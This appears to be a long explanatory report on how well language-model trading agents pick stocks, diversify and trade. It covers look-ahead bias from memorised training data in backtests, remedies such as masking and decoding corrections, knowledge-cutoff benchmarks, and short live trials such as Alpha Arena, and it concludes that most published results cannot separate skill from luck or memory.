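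Agents often failed because they asked too few questions. They raised only 54% to 64% of the details missing from the opening request, and when a detail never came up, they usually got it wrong in the strategy. A customer can reduce this problem by writing down the rules for choosing stocks, sizing positions and selling before asking for a backtest.

Cao and colleagues gave a Claude agent a memory and detailed feedback after each attempt, and it eventually passed all ten tasks. But it needed a median of 34.5 attempts per task, and a customer with a new strategy would see the result of the first attempt.

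### Which stocks models recommend

Stock recommendations can't be marked against a set of correct answers, so researchers look at which stocks models choose and how those stocks perform afterwards. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, a preliminary report from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected recommendations from several models every day. They recorded each recommendation before the stock's later returns were known, so the models couldn't have learned the outcome in training.

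The models recommended undiversified portfolios. They favoured large companies, stocks that had recently risen, and stocks with a high price relative to book value, which is the company's assets minus its debts as recorded in its accounts. Carlin and colleagues found that the models chose stocks mainly by how much media attention the companies received.

The portfolios didn't earn a statistically significant abnormal return, whether the researchers held them or traded actively. An abnormal return is the return minus that of stocks with similar size, recent performance and price relative to book value. If a recommended stock gains 12% while similar stocks gain 11%, its abnormal return is one percentage point, because an investor could have earned the other 11% without the model. The result doesn't rule out a small advantage, which could take years to detect because stock returns vary so much.

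Steven Edwards tested whether a model gives more varied advice when it plays different investors. He created 100 personas, including value investors, momentum traders and contrarians, and asked GPT-4o to name 50 US stocks as each one. He then built a portfolio from the 50 stocks named most often. QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) reports that 46 of these 50 also appeared when Edwards used a single neutral prompt. Samples of 25 personas produced about 88% of the full group's list.

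Edwards concludes that the personas don't form opinions independently and that their combined list reflects media prominence. But the 92% figure applies only to the combined list. The individual lists did differ, since the personas named 1,059 different stocks in total. Counting mentions removed most of these differences, because a stock that only the value investors choose can't get as many mentions as one that almost every persona names. The experiment shows that polling many personas adds little to asking once, but using a single persona may still change which stocks the model recommends to a customer.

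When Edwards weighted each stock by the company's market value, the combined portfolio returned 29.5% a year over 561 trading days from January 2024, compared with 15.3% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. About ten percentage points a year remained after adjusting for six common sources of stock returns, and this was statistically significant. Edwards thinks the most likely explanation is the portfolio's large holdings in big technology companies during an AI boom, rather than skill. The test covers only one such period, so it can't separate skill from the effect of the boom.

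### Preferences for particular companies and sectors

A model may judge some companies more favourably than others on the same evidence. *Are LLMs Rational Investors?* (2024) tested this by changing only the company named in a news item, and found that most of the models changed their scores. The correlation between scores and companies' market values was below 0.1 for every model, so company size explained little of the difference.

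These preferences also differ between models. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) measured models' preferences for sectors, company sizes and recent winners, then tested those preferences against contradictory evidence. The strength of the sector preferences varied significantly between models, and GPT-4.1 had almost no preference for companies of a particular size. Changing the model behind an agent may therefore change which stocks the agent favours, even if its instructions stay the same.

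A model's preference is harder to tell from a justified opinion when the evidence about each company also differs. In *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 scored company filings while playing different kinds of investor. In all but one role, it gave energy companies the lowest average score, and real estate companies had the highest average overall. This could be bias, or the energy companies' filings may have contained worse news.

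The effect of the role is clearer because the filings were the same for every role. The gap between a filing's highest and lowest score averaged 0.66 for real estate companies and 0.52 for utilities. Those gaps are large compared with the average scores of 0.327 for a buy-only investor reading about real estate and −0.270 for a short seller reading about energy. Some of the gap may be random variation, since noisy scores would differ even if the role had no effect. Still, the role may matter a great deal when a model judges one company, even if it barely affects a list pooled from 100 personas.

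### Measuring diversification

A simple measure of concentration is the sum of the squared portfolio shares, also known as the Herfindahl index:

concentration = w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²

Each w is the share of the portfolio in one holding. For shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the sum of squares is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Dividing 1 by this sum gives the equivalent number of equal holdings, about 3.3, so the portfolio is a little more concentrated than four equal holdings would be.

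The measure ignores whether the holdings move together. Correlation describes this on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two stocks' returns have no linear relationship and 1 means that they always move in step. For two holdings with volatilities σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the volatility of the portfolio is:

portfolio volatility = √(w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose a portfolio is split equally between two stocks, each with a volatility of 20%. If their correlation is zero, the portfolio's volatility is 14.1%, almost a third lower than that of either stock alone. If their correlation is 0.9, the portfolio's volatility is 19.5%, so adding the second stock barely reduces the risk. The concentration is 0.50 in both cases.

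A less concentrated portfolio can even be more volatile. For example, an investor might hold two classes of shares in the same company, which move almost identically, and one unrelated stock, all with a volatility of 20%. Putting a third of the money in each gives a concentration of 0.33 and a volatility of about 14.9%, because two thirds of the money is in one company. Putting a quarter in each share class and half in the unrelated stock lowers the volatility to 14.1% but raises the concentration to 0.375. A minimum-variance optimizer, which chooses the weights that minimize estimated volatility, would pick the second portfolio.

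### The 51-stock experiment

*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) compared language models with such an optimizer. Xue ran the experiment in TradeArena, a test system also used in the paper to look for warning signs before losses. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made 40 hourly decisions about a simulated portfolio of 51 US stocks, each time setting a target weight for every stock. Software then reduced positions above 8% of the portfolio and limited how much the portfolio could change at once.

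The average correlation between pairs of stocks was only 0.219, but Xue calculates that the 51 stocks offered only as much diversification as 4.56 independent ones. A model that ignored correlation could therefore easily overestimate how diversified its portfolio was.

Some models asked to put the whole portfolio or more into two highly correlated stocks. GPT-5.5 asked for a combined 160% in GOOGL and GOOG, two classes of shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, with a return correlation of 0.994. The software allowed 9.5%. GPT-5.5 also asked for 160% in Exxon Mobil and Chevron (correlation 0.905), while Gemini asked for 100% in Home Depot and Lowe's (0.924). The models mostly justified each stock separately, often by citing its recent rise, and rarely mentioned diversification or correlation.

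Xue calls this a correlation blind spot. The examples show that the models failed to treat two nearly identical shares as one investment, but not how often this happened or whether the models gave more weight to related stocks than to unrelated ones. If GPT-5.5 requested an 80% weight for every stock it rated favorably, two unrelated stocks would also add up to 160%. Comparing the requested weights for all 1,275 possible pairs would settle this.

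The results for whole portfolios are less clear:

| Portfolio | Concentration | Equivalent equal holdings | Cuts by the software | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.019 | about 51 | 2,040 | 0.7% |
| Minimum variance | 0.023 | 43 | 357 | −0.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.035 | 29 | 1,200 | −0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.045 | 22 | 2,924 | −2.2% |
| Rule-based strategy | 0.062 | 16 | 672 | −1.4% |
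| Rule-based strategy, delayed orders | 0.081 | 12 | 672 | 2.0% |

Both models' portfolios were more concentrated than the minimum-variance portfolio but less concentrated than a simple rule-based strategy's, so concentration wasn't unique to language models. The figures seem to describe the portfolios after the software cut the holdings, since two holdings of 80% would alone give a concentration of 1.28. The models' own choices were therefore far more concentrated than the figures in the table.

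Xue also treats the number of cuts as a sign of poor diversification. But the software made 2,040 cuts to the buy-and-hold portfolio, one for every stock at every decision, even though that portfolio was the most evenly spread of all. The count must therefore partly reflect something else, such as the limit on how fast a portfolio could change.

The returns can't show whether either model trades profitably, and Xue doesn't claim that they do. Delaying the rule-based strategy's orders happened to turn a 1.4% loss into a 2.0% gain, a change of 3.4 percentage points, which is larger than the 2.9-point difference between GPT-5.5 and buying and holding.

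Forty trading hours are about six trading days, and luck can outweigh skill even over a month. If the gap between an agent's daily return and the market's has a standard deviation of 1%, an agent skilled enough to beat the market by 5% a year would need around 40 years for its advantage to reach twice its standard error.

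## Backtests on historical prices

Live trading produces only one day of results per day, so most evidence about trading agents comes from backtests. In a backtest, the agent trades on historical prices and receives only the information available on each past date. It can cover years of market history in hours or days.

A backtest works for a conventional trading program because the program has only the data the tester gives it. A language model has also learned from text written after the period being tested. If a model trained in 2024 is tested on trading through February 2020, the tester can hide the March prices but can't remove what the model learned about the pandemic crash in training. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, a model given companies' earnings calls from 2019 named COVID-19 as a risk. Look-ahead bias is the inflation of test results by this kind of knowledge.

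### Errors that any backtest can have

Backtests had other problems long before language models. One is ordinary leakage, where the data used for a decision includes later information, such as a fourth-quarter figure in a third-quarter decision. A tester can find this leakage by checking dates.

Survivorship bias comes from testing only companies that lasted or became successful. A test that starts in 2005 but uses ten stocks chosen because they are well known today leaves out the companies that went bankrupt in between. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model strategies over two decades and more than 100 stocks, and found that the advantages reported in earlier studies shrank.

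Trading costs matter most for agents that trade often. If buying costs 0.05% and selling costs 0.15%, replacing a whole portfolio costs 0.2%. An agent that does this 50 times a year has to earn about 10% a year to break even.

Trying many strategies also produces false successes. If 20 useless strategies each have an independent 5% chance of looking statistically significant, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A researcher who reports only that one will seem to have found a strategy that works.

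A careful tester can correct all four errors by changing the data or the calculations. Look-ahead bias is harder to correct because it comes from the model.

### What models remember

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for economic and market figures on specific dates. For dates before its knowledge cutoff in October 2023, the model could give the exact level of the S&P 500 on some days and the unemployment rate to a tenth of a percentage point. It recalled nothing after the cutoff. It could also give individual share prices, especially recent ones and those of prominent companies.

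Telling a model to ignore its knowledge of later events had no visible effect in one test. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o not to use information from after 2010, then asked whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in various quarters. Its accuracy was 97.6% for quarters before 2010, 98.0% for later quarters up to its actual training cutoff, and 40% for quarters after that cutoff.

They also argue that no backtest inside the training period can measure a model's forecasting skill. If the model has seen the outcome, a correct forecast could come from either skill or memory. A wrong forecast is also ambiguous, because the model may be imitating someone who doesn't know the outcome. The argument covers tasks such as judging the tone of a 2007 article about housing, which a model may rate more negatively if it has learned about the 2008 crisis, but not tasks whose answer doesn't depend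 on later events, such as copying a company's revenue from a filing.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) looked for the effect in trading results by running five published agent designs on GPT-4o with Nasdaq-100 stocks. One test covered the second and third quarters of 2021, before the model's cutoff, and the other covered the second half of 2024. The market rose by a little over 13% in both periods. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the second period, and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower.

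Look-ahead bias would produce drops like these, but comparing two half-years can't show that it caused them, because markets with the same overall return can still differ in volatility and in which stocks rise. In a second experiment, the researchers altered the news, prices or indicators that the agents received, and 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same. This is also consistent with the agents relying on memory, although an agent that nearly always predicts a rise would give the same result.

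### Finding where a model's knowledge ends

A tester can avoid testing a model on outcomes it remembers by starting the backtest after the model's knowledge ends. The developer's stated cutoff only approximates that date, so three benchmarks from 2026 measured the date from models' answers.

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,226 dated facts about US share prices, the economy and interest-rate decisions. It scored numerical answers only where repeating the previous month's value would be wrong. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) asked 200 multiple-choice questions about each month from January 2023 to September 2026, then fitted a curve in which accuracy starts high, declines, and settles at a low level.

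| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured end of knowledge | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | second quarter of 2021 | Qian and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | third quarter of 2024 | Qian and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | *FinCutBench* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | *FinCutBench* |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | *FinCutBench* |
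| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | *FinCutBench* |

The *FinCutBench* dates mark the first month when a model's accuracy is at the low level, so they are slightly later than the last month of high accuracy. Even so, Astra's accuracy was above the low level in May, after its stated cutoff. The evidence for Sol is weaker because repeating the analysis on resampled questions gave dates from March to June.

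*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) found differences in the other direction, with knowledge ending as much as eight months before the stated date. Jia counted a month as known if the model recalled the outcome from the date alone in more than two of 20 attempts. If the stated date is too late, the tester loses some usable months, but if it is too early, the test includes outcomes that the model may know.

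Asking a model whether it knows a fact is an unreliable way to find out. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 76% of the scored facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the facts overall. Of the facts it said it didn't know, it got 61% right, compared with about 27% expected from guessing. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then picked the correct answer, $55.51. Telling it to answer as of an earlier date cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%, and a backtest would have counted those answers as forecasts.

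*FinCutBench* also tested how much this knowledge affects financial tasks, with mixed results. Each month, four models sorted 30 US and 30 Chinese assets into three groups by expected return. The researchers measured the correlation between these groups and the actual returns, then subtracted an older model's correlation for the same month. After the models' knowledge cutoffs, this difference fell by an average of 0.33 in the United States but only 0.05 in China, a drop that could be due to chance. Three of the four models could be tested on only three months after their cutoffs.

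The same models were also tested on recalling and forecasting company earnings. Sol recalled 87% of the earnings figures published before its knowledge started to decline and 31% of those published after it had ended. But when it forecast earnings from older financial data, its errors grew no more than the older model's did. So a model can recall an outcome without forecasting it much better.

### Removing names and dates

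The simplest remedy is masking, which means replacing names and dates with neutral labels, as Regan and Xie did with their options data.

Masking often fails with text because the remaining details identify the company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from an earnings call by the furniture company Ethan Allen. GPT-4o still identified the company, quarter and year. It also recognized every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

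Prices are harder to recognize. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study by Tsinghua University and the AI company StepFun, asked ten models to identify the stock and date from the masked price data its trading agents would see. No model named the right stock on its first guess more than 3.0% of the time. With five guesses at the stock and a margin of seven trading days on the date, the best model got both right in 1.5% of cases.

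Removing dates alone can also change a model's predictions. Jia gave models monthly economic data with the correct date, no date, or a date shifted by several years, and asked for market predictions. Showing the correct date made all six 2026 models tested more pessimistic about crisis months relative to calm ones. When the date was false, their pessimism followed the false date rather than the data.

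Masking also removes legitimate knowledge. Ren and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-3.5 rated news headlines with and without company names. Trades based on the anonymous headlines earned more, even during the model's training period, because the model's general associations with a company hurt its ratings more than hindsight helped them. A change in returns after masking therefore doesn't measure look-ahead bias alone.

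### Models trained only on earlier text

A more thorough remedy is to train a model only on text published up to a given date, then use it only for later periods. ChronoGPT-Instruct is a series of such models, one for each year. According to Ren and colleagues, trades based on its forecasts had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, while two unrestricted models reached 1.53 and 1.76. They infer that at least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictability was genuine. The share could be higher because the restricted models may also be less capable.

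This result is more encouraging than the one in *Profit Mirage*, although the two studies tested different tasks. However, training a new model for every test date is expensive, which has kept the available models small. Qian and colleagues tested three families of these models and found accuracy close to chance both before and after the training cutoff. Such models are of little use for judging a frontier model, which may be more skilled and may also have memorized more.

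### Subtracting or filtering out memories

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, propose a method called FinCAD that changes how an existing model generates text. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. FinCAD runs the model twice, once with the financial data and once with a prompt designed to bring out its memory of the stock and date. It then combines the scores:

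adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the data gives "buy" a score of 2 and "sell" a score of 1, which makes "buy" 73% likely if these are the only choices, while the memory prompt gives them scores of 3 and 0. With α = 0.5, "buy" becomes 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and "sell" becomes 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, so the two are equally likely.

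The method chooses α separately for each stock and date. It prompts the model to recall whether the stock rose or fell, and applies a correction only if the model is more confident than usual for that stock. A model that is consistently optimistic about Nvidia therefore receives little correction unless it is unusually certain about a particular date.

Li and colleagues backtested five models on Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon from 2010 to 2020. FinCAD reduced Qwen2.5-14B's final balance by an average of 45%. The model's Nvidia account, which started with $100,000, ended with $237,000 with FinCAD and $1,089,000 without it. In the 2025 backtest, which covered a period after the models' cutoffs, FinCAD changed Qwen2.5-14B's results for only two of the five stocks, improving both slightly.

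The method may lower an agent's balance by making the model worse at reading the data, as well as by removing memories. Li and colleagues checked for this on general tests with a fixed α. Average accuracy changed little for four of the five models, but one model's score on a maths test fell by 21 points. The uncorrected agents also usually ended with less than someone who held the stock, which suggests that a model can have memorised later events and still trade badly.

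Li and colleagues then ranked 11 models by their Sharpe ratios on a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The correlation between the 2010–2020 ranking and the 2025 ranking rose from 0.78 to 0.85 with FinCAD. It fell to 0.55 when they removed names and to 0.48 when they gave the models a stronger instruction against hindsight. They tested only one fund and one later year, with one run per condition, so the improvement may not appear in other tests. FinCAD also needs access to the model's scores, and they have tried it only on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

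Another approach keeps the model unchanged and discards forecasts that appear to be recalled from training. It uses membership inference, which estimates from a model's token probabilities whether a text was in its training data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses a related score to diagnose the bias in a whole set of forecasts. Ren and colleagues report that forecasts in that study were more predictive where the score was high, and that this link disappeared after the training cutoff.

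Using such scores to filter individual forecasts has not worked. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) first reported in March 2026 that a filter improved the Sharpe ratio by 49%, to 4.11, but the paper's second version withdraws the result. The first version charged trading costs to the other strategies but not to its own. It also treated test dates about 21 days apart as consecutive trading days, which inflated every Sharpe ratio by a factor of about 4.5. The filter removed nothing for more than half of the stock and date pairs.

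The corrected study tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. Roy and colleagues asked whether the scores could show which models had a given date in their training data. The raw scores seemed very good at this, but they mostly reflected differences between the models, since some models score higher on everything. When the researchers adjusted for each model's usual score, the results were close to guessing. No filter beat the unfiltered forecasts after costs, and dropping the weakest model worked better than any filter.

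### Testing only after the cutoff

The cleanest way to keep a model from remembering the prices it is tested on is to use only prices from after its knowledge cutoff. *StockBench* (2025) did this, with agents trading a fixed set of large Dow Jones stocks daily for four months. Some agents made money, but they rarely beat simple baselines.

This design prevents models from relying on remembered outcomes if the training cutoff is correct. *StockBench* leaves out trading costs and slippage, which favours agents that trade often, and its four-month test period is far too short to establish skill. The available test period also restarts with each new model, so a tester comparing an old model with a new one can use only the months that neither has seen.

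### When an agent beats the index

Zhu and colleagues hid stock names and dates from ten trading agents and also tested where the agents' returns came from. The agents traded the stocks in China's CSI 300 index from January 2024 to April 10, 2026. They paid trading fees, and their orders went through at the next day's opening price. Five of the ten beat the index, which rose 36.9%. The best, Qwen3.6-Plus, gained 85.3%, and the worst, Kimi K2.6, lost 24.2%.

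To separate luck in the market from skill at choosing stocks, the researchers fitted this regression each day:

stock return = common return + Σ (style exposure × style return) + remainder

A stock's return can be split into three parts. The common return is shared by all the stocks, the style return comes from traits such as high volatility or a recent price rise, and the remainder belongs to the individual stock. Suppose the common return is 1% one day and volatile stocks earn an extra 0.5%. If an agent holds a volatile stock that rises 1.2%, the remainder is −0.3%, so choosing that stock lowered the agent's selection return even though the stock made money. The selection return, also called selection alpha, is the sum of these remainders over the portfolio.

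| Agent | Total return | Common return | Style | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | 41.8% | 29.2% | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 40.0% | 11.8% | −14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 35.0% | 16.6% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | 38.3% | 23.6% | −38.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | 32.1% | 22.0% | −77.8% |

Nine of the ten agents had a negative selection return, and Claude Opus 4.7's was close to zero. The agents that beat the index did so mostly because they held stocks in a rising market and favoured investment styles that did well. The four agents with the worst selection returns also traded the most.

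The three components don't add up to the total return. Total returns are medians over several runs, while the components are averages, which may explain why GPT-5.5's components sum to only 36.9% when its total return is 61.3%. If so, its returns varied a lot from run to run, and the 61.3% is weaker evidence of how well the model trades than it seems.

Conventional machine-learning models trained on past prices did at least as well. The best of 18 gained 86.6% with a maximum drawdown of 7.4%, compared with 24.5% for Qwen3.6-Plus. The conventional model's result may also be partly due to luck, because it was the best of many attempts.

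Hiding stock names affected the agents' explanations much more clearly than their profits. When names were visible, StepFun's model described one stock as a "liquor leader", although it had received only price and volume data. It cited recent returns and volatility instead when names were hidden. Its median return over ten short periods was −2.1% with names and −1.8% without them. Hiding names therefore removes one source of error, but this test doesn't show that the error had been raising the model's returns.

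*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in three US markets. Beta is the return from exposure to the market as a whole, and alpha is what remains after subtracting such exposures. Agents saw each headline only after the minute it was published, which prevented ordinary leakage from the news. They earned as much without the headlines as with them, and a simple trend-following rule made more money than any agent. Telling GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain cut its share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points and its maximum drawdown by 9.4 points. Such an instruction can improve or worsen an agent's results without changing its ability to choose stocks.

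The same caution applies to a simulation by JPMorgan in which agents beat a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds. An agent that held 80% stocks in a rising market would probably beat that portfolio without any skill at choosing investments. If the simulated period came before the models' training cutoffs, memory of that period could also account for some of the gain. A fair comparison would use a period after the cutoffs and a benchmark with the same share in stocks as the agents' portfolios.

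### Rules for reporting a backtest

Ye, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alpha Illusion* that published returns can't yet be used to tell predictive skill from remembered outcomes, omitted trading costs and luck in short tests. Their conclusion, which harbourfrontquant quotes in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, calls six proposed reporting rules, P1 to P6, "minimum bookkeeping". The rules are meant to show whether a study offers a historical backtest, a prototype, a system ready for use, or proof that an agent can trade on its own. Each claim needs a different level of evidence.

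*Agentic Trading* (2026) has a more specific checklist for studies that search for profitable signals. Researchers should split their data by time and keep a sealed portion for the final test. They should also report costs and how orders were filled, define the factors they used, and publish their files and logs. The sealed portion limits the damage from trying many strategies, but it doesn't prevent look-ahead bias if the model's training data covers what happened during those months.

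Ye and colleagues think problems would remain even with a perfect backtest. A model's expressed confidence isn't a probability a trader can use to set a position size, and a model that explains the market well can still place inaccurate orders. A model's preference for certain kinds of stock can also expose a portfolio to risks that nobody chose. They recommend using language models to extract information from text, and separate programs to make forecasts, set position sizes and place orders. A tester could then check the forecasting program with an ordinary backtest, but the extracted information could still reflect hindsight if the model had to judge what was important.

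## Live trading trials

A live trial avoids look-ahead bias because the agent receives each price as the market produces it. *StockBench* requires its designers to know exactly when a model's knowledge ends, but a live trial doesn't require this of testers.

Because live trials run in real time, most have lasted only two weeks to two months, and the market may only rise or only fall in that time. The agents in a trial usually trade the same few assets on the same days, so their results are not independent. In a trial with 20 agents, at least one is also likely to do well by luck. Researchers can't repeat the trial to check whether a result was luck, because rerunning the agents on the same prices would be a backtest.

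### How little a short record proves

A common way to judge a track record is the t-statistic, which divides an average return by its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that average. For n daily returns above the risk-free rate, the standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. The t-statistic is therefore the daily Sharpe ratio times √n. The annual Sharpe ratio is the daily one times √252, so:

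t ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √(years observed)

Researchers usually look for a t-statistic of at least 2, because chance alone produces a value that far from zero only about one time in 20. An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years, on average, to reach that threshold. Half of such agents would still be below it after four years because of bad luck, and it would take about eight years for 80% of them to reach it.

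Over 50 trading days, an observed annualized Sharpe ratio of 2 gives a t-statistic of 2 × √(50/252), or about 0.9. An agent whose true ratio was zero would do at least that well almost one time in five. Measuring returns every hour doesn't help, because the lower Sharpe ratio per hour offsets the larger number of observations.

This calculation compares the agent's return only with the risk-free rate. To test skill at choosing stocks, a tester should subtract the return of a suitable index from the agent's return.

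### Trials with simulated money

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models, the most in any of these trials, over 50 trading days from August 18 to October 24, 2025. Each day, an agent saw its holdings, recent prices and news summaries, then divided simulated money between 15 large US stocks and cash. It managed a second portfolio on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events such as a US recession. The agents paid no trading costs.

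All 21 stock portfolios made money, from 1.8% for a reasoning version of Qwen3 to 6.3% for GPT-4.1. But the results table has no buy-and-hold portfolio for comparison, so a rising market could explain the gains. GPT-4.1 also had the best Sharpe ratio, 2.64, but its t-statistic was only 1.2. If 21 agents with a true ratio of zero had made independent bets, at least one would have done this well 93% of the time. The agents' bets overlapped, which lowers that chance but also means the trial provides less evidence than 21 independent portfolios would. On October 10, when most of the stocks fell sharply, every agent lost money.

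On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 agents lost money, and the average return was −22%. GPT-4.1 lost 34% there. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the agents' Sharpe ratios in the two markets. The models' stock returns also had almost no correlation (0.05) with their scores on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes.

*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) combined four agent designs with five models and ran all 20 agents in Agent Market Arena from August 1 to September 30, 2025. Once a day, each agent chose to buy, hold or sell Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ethereum in a simulated account, where selling was a bet that the price would fall.

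Qian and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that agents can consistently outperform buying and holding. Tesla's shares rose 46.9%, while the best of the 20 agents gained 40.8%. Most agents beat BioMarin's shares, which fell 6.9%, but an agent that never traded would have beaten them too.

*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave six models only prices and their current holdings, so they had to search for news on their own. The paper describes "real economic consequences", but its tools work with a simulated clock and update the models' balances themselves, so the money appears to have been simulated too.

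| Market | Dates in 2025 | Index | Best agent | Worst agent | Agents above the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stocks | October 1 to November 7 | 1.9% | MiniMax-M2, 9.6% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.1% | 3 of 6 |
| Chinese stocks | October 1 to November 7 | 1.7% | MiniMax-M2, 1.3% | Qwen3-Max, −3.9% | 0 of 6 |
| Cryptocurrencies | November 1 to 14 | −14.3% | DeepSeek-V3.1, −12.2% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, −18.6% | 1 of 6 |

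Fan and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's crypto result to its large cash holdings, which peaked at about 41%, and to buying when prices dipped. Cash alone could explain the result, since an agent that kept 15% in cash and the rest in the index would have done just as well. Fan and colleagues also infer that agents beat the index more easily in highly liquid markets like the United States, but a single period of about five weeks is not enough to distinguish the effect of a market's structure from the effect of its recent prices.

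In the newest trial, the University of Hong Kong's business school started ten agents in April 2026 with $100,000 each and the same tools, live data and leverage settings. The agents could trade major currency pairs, the S&P index and precious metals. *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), the school's announcement, doesn't state whether the money was real.

After six weeks, Qwen3.5 Plus had gained 9.9% and DeepSeek V3.2 had lost 15.1%. GPT-5.4 and Zhipu's GLM roughly broke even, while Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax's model had larger losses. The announcement is inconsistent about the winner, since another passage credits Kimi K2.5 with the strongest return. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000 trades, while the three most profitable models each made 500 to 800. But trading less didn't guarantee a better result, since Grok-4.1 Fast made only about 200 trades and wasn't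 among those three. The trial is continuing, and HKU Business School warns against treating the results as a measure of long-term ability.

### Alpha Arena and real money

Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1, used real money. In its first season, from October 18 to early November 2025, six models received $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency perpetuals, which are contracts that track a coin's price, never expire and allow leverage. Nof1's post, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, states that all six received the same prompt and only numerical market data. The maximum leverage was 20 times, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese-language account of both seasons.

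Reports of the final results differ on how much the losing models lost. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* uses balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, posted, and notes that the contest's website showed worse figures.

| Model | Return, Sina | Return, ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 22% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% | −42% |
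| Grok 4 | −45% | −58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% | −46% |
| GPT-5 | −63% | −59% |

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* also gives a 63% loss for GPT-5. The six accounts together lost 28% to 30% of their money by either set of figures.

*Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) reports that Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money by October 27, halfway through the contest. Ross simulated a strategy that traded the same coins at random, with similar leverage and frequency, and found that it matched the best model's profit about 10% of the time. With six independent random traders, the chance of at least one matching that profit would have been 47%. Soon after October 27, the market turned and the models lost most of their gains.

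The second contest, called Season 1.5, ran for about two weeks from November 20, 2025. Eight models traded tokens that tracked six US technology stocks and the Nasdaq-100 index. Each model had four accounts of $10,000, for a total of $320,000 across all eight models. One account was a baseline, one required strict limits on losses, one let the model see its rivals' results, and one allowed maximum leverage.

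Only six of the 32 accounts made money, and all 32 together lost about a third of their capital, according to a Bloomberg article that ThinkAdvisor (2026) reprinted. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% in the account where it could see its rivals' results. It made 158 trades there, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions. If each of Qwen's trades had been worth half the starting capital and cost 0.05% of its value, the total cost would have been about 35% of that capital.

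These trials do not establish that agents make money in simulations and lose it in real markets. Real accounts incur fees and slippage, which *LiveTradeBench* left out, but Alpha Arena's agents could also use far more leverage and traded different assets. A fair comparison would run the same agent in a real and a simulated account at the same time.

Some of the models' trading patterns persisted across both seasons. Claude rarely bet on falling prices in either contest, while Gemini did so readily. Trading frequency was less stable, and Qwen made only 43 trades in the entire first season. The assets, instructions and some model versions changed between seasons, so it isn't clear what caused the difference.

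Success in one trial didn't always carry over to others. Qwen3-Max won Alpha Arena's first season but came fifth of six in *AI-Trader*'s US stock trial, held at about the same time. DeepSeek V3.1 came second in both, but 16th of 21 in *LiveTradeBench*'s stock trading.

Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, compared 11 such contests. In every contest at least one model made money, but the median model made money in only two. Moran considers most of the contests too short and noisy for firm conclusions. He also expects the same agents would do better inside a hedge fund, with private research and better order execution.

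Public contests may also be misleading because successful traders have a reason to stay quiet. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues this in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*. He finds the public results so far indistinguishable from random, but those results come from agents people chose to publicize, which may not include the best ones.

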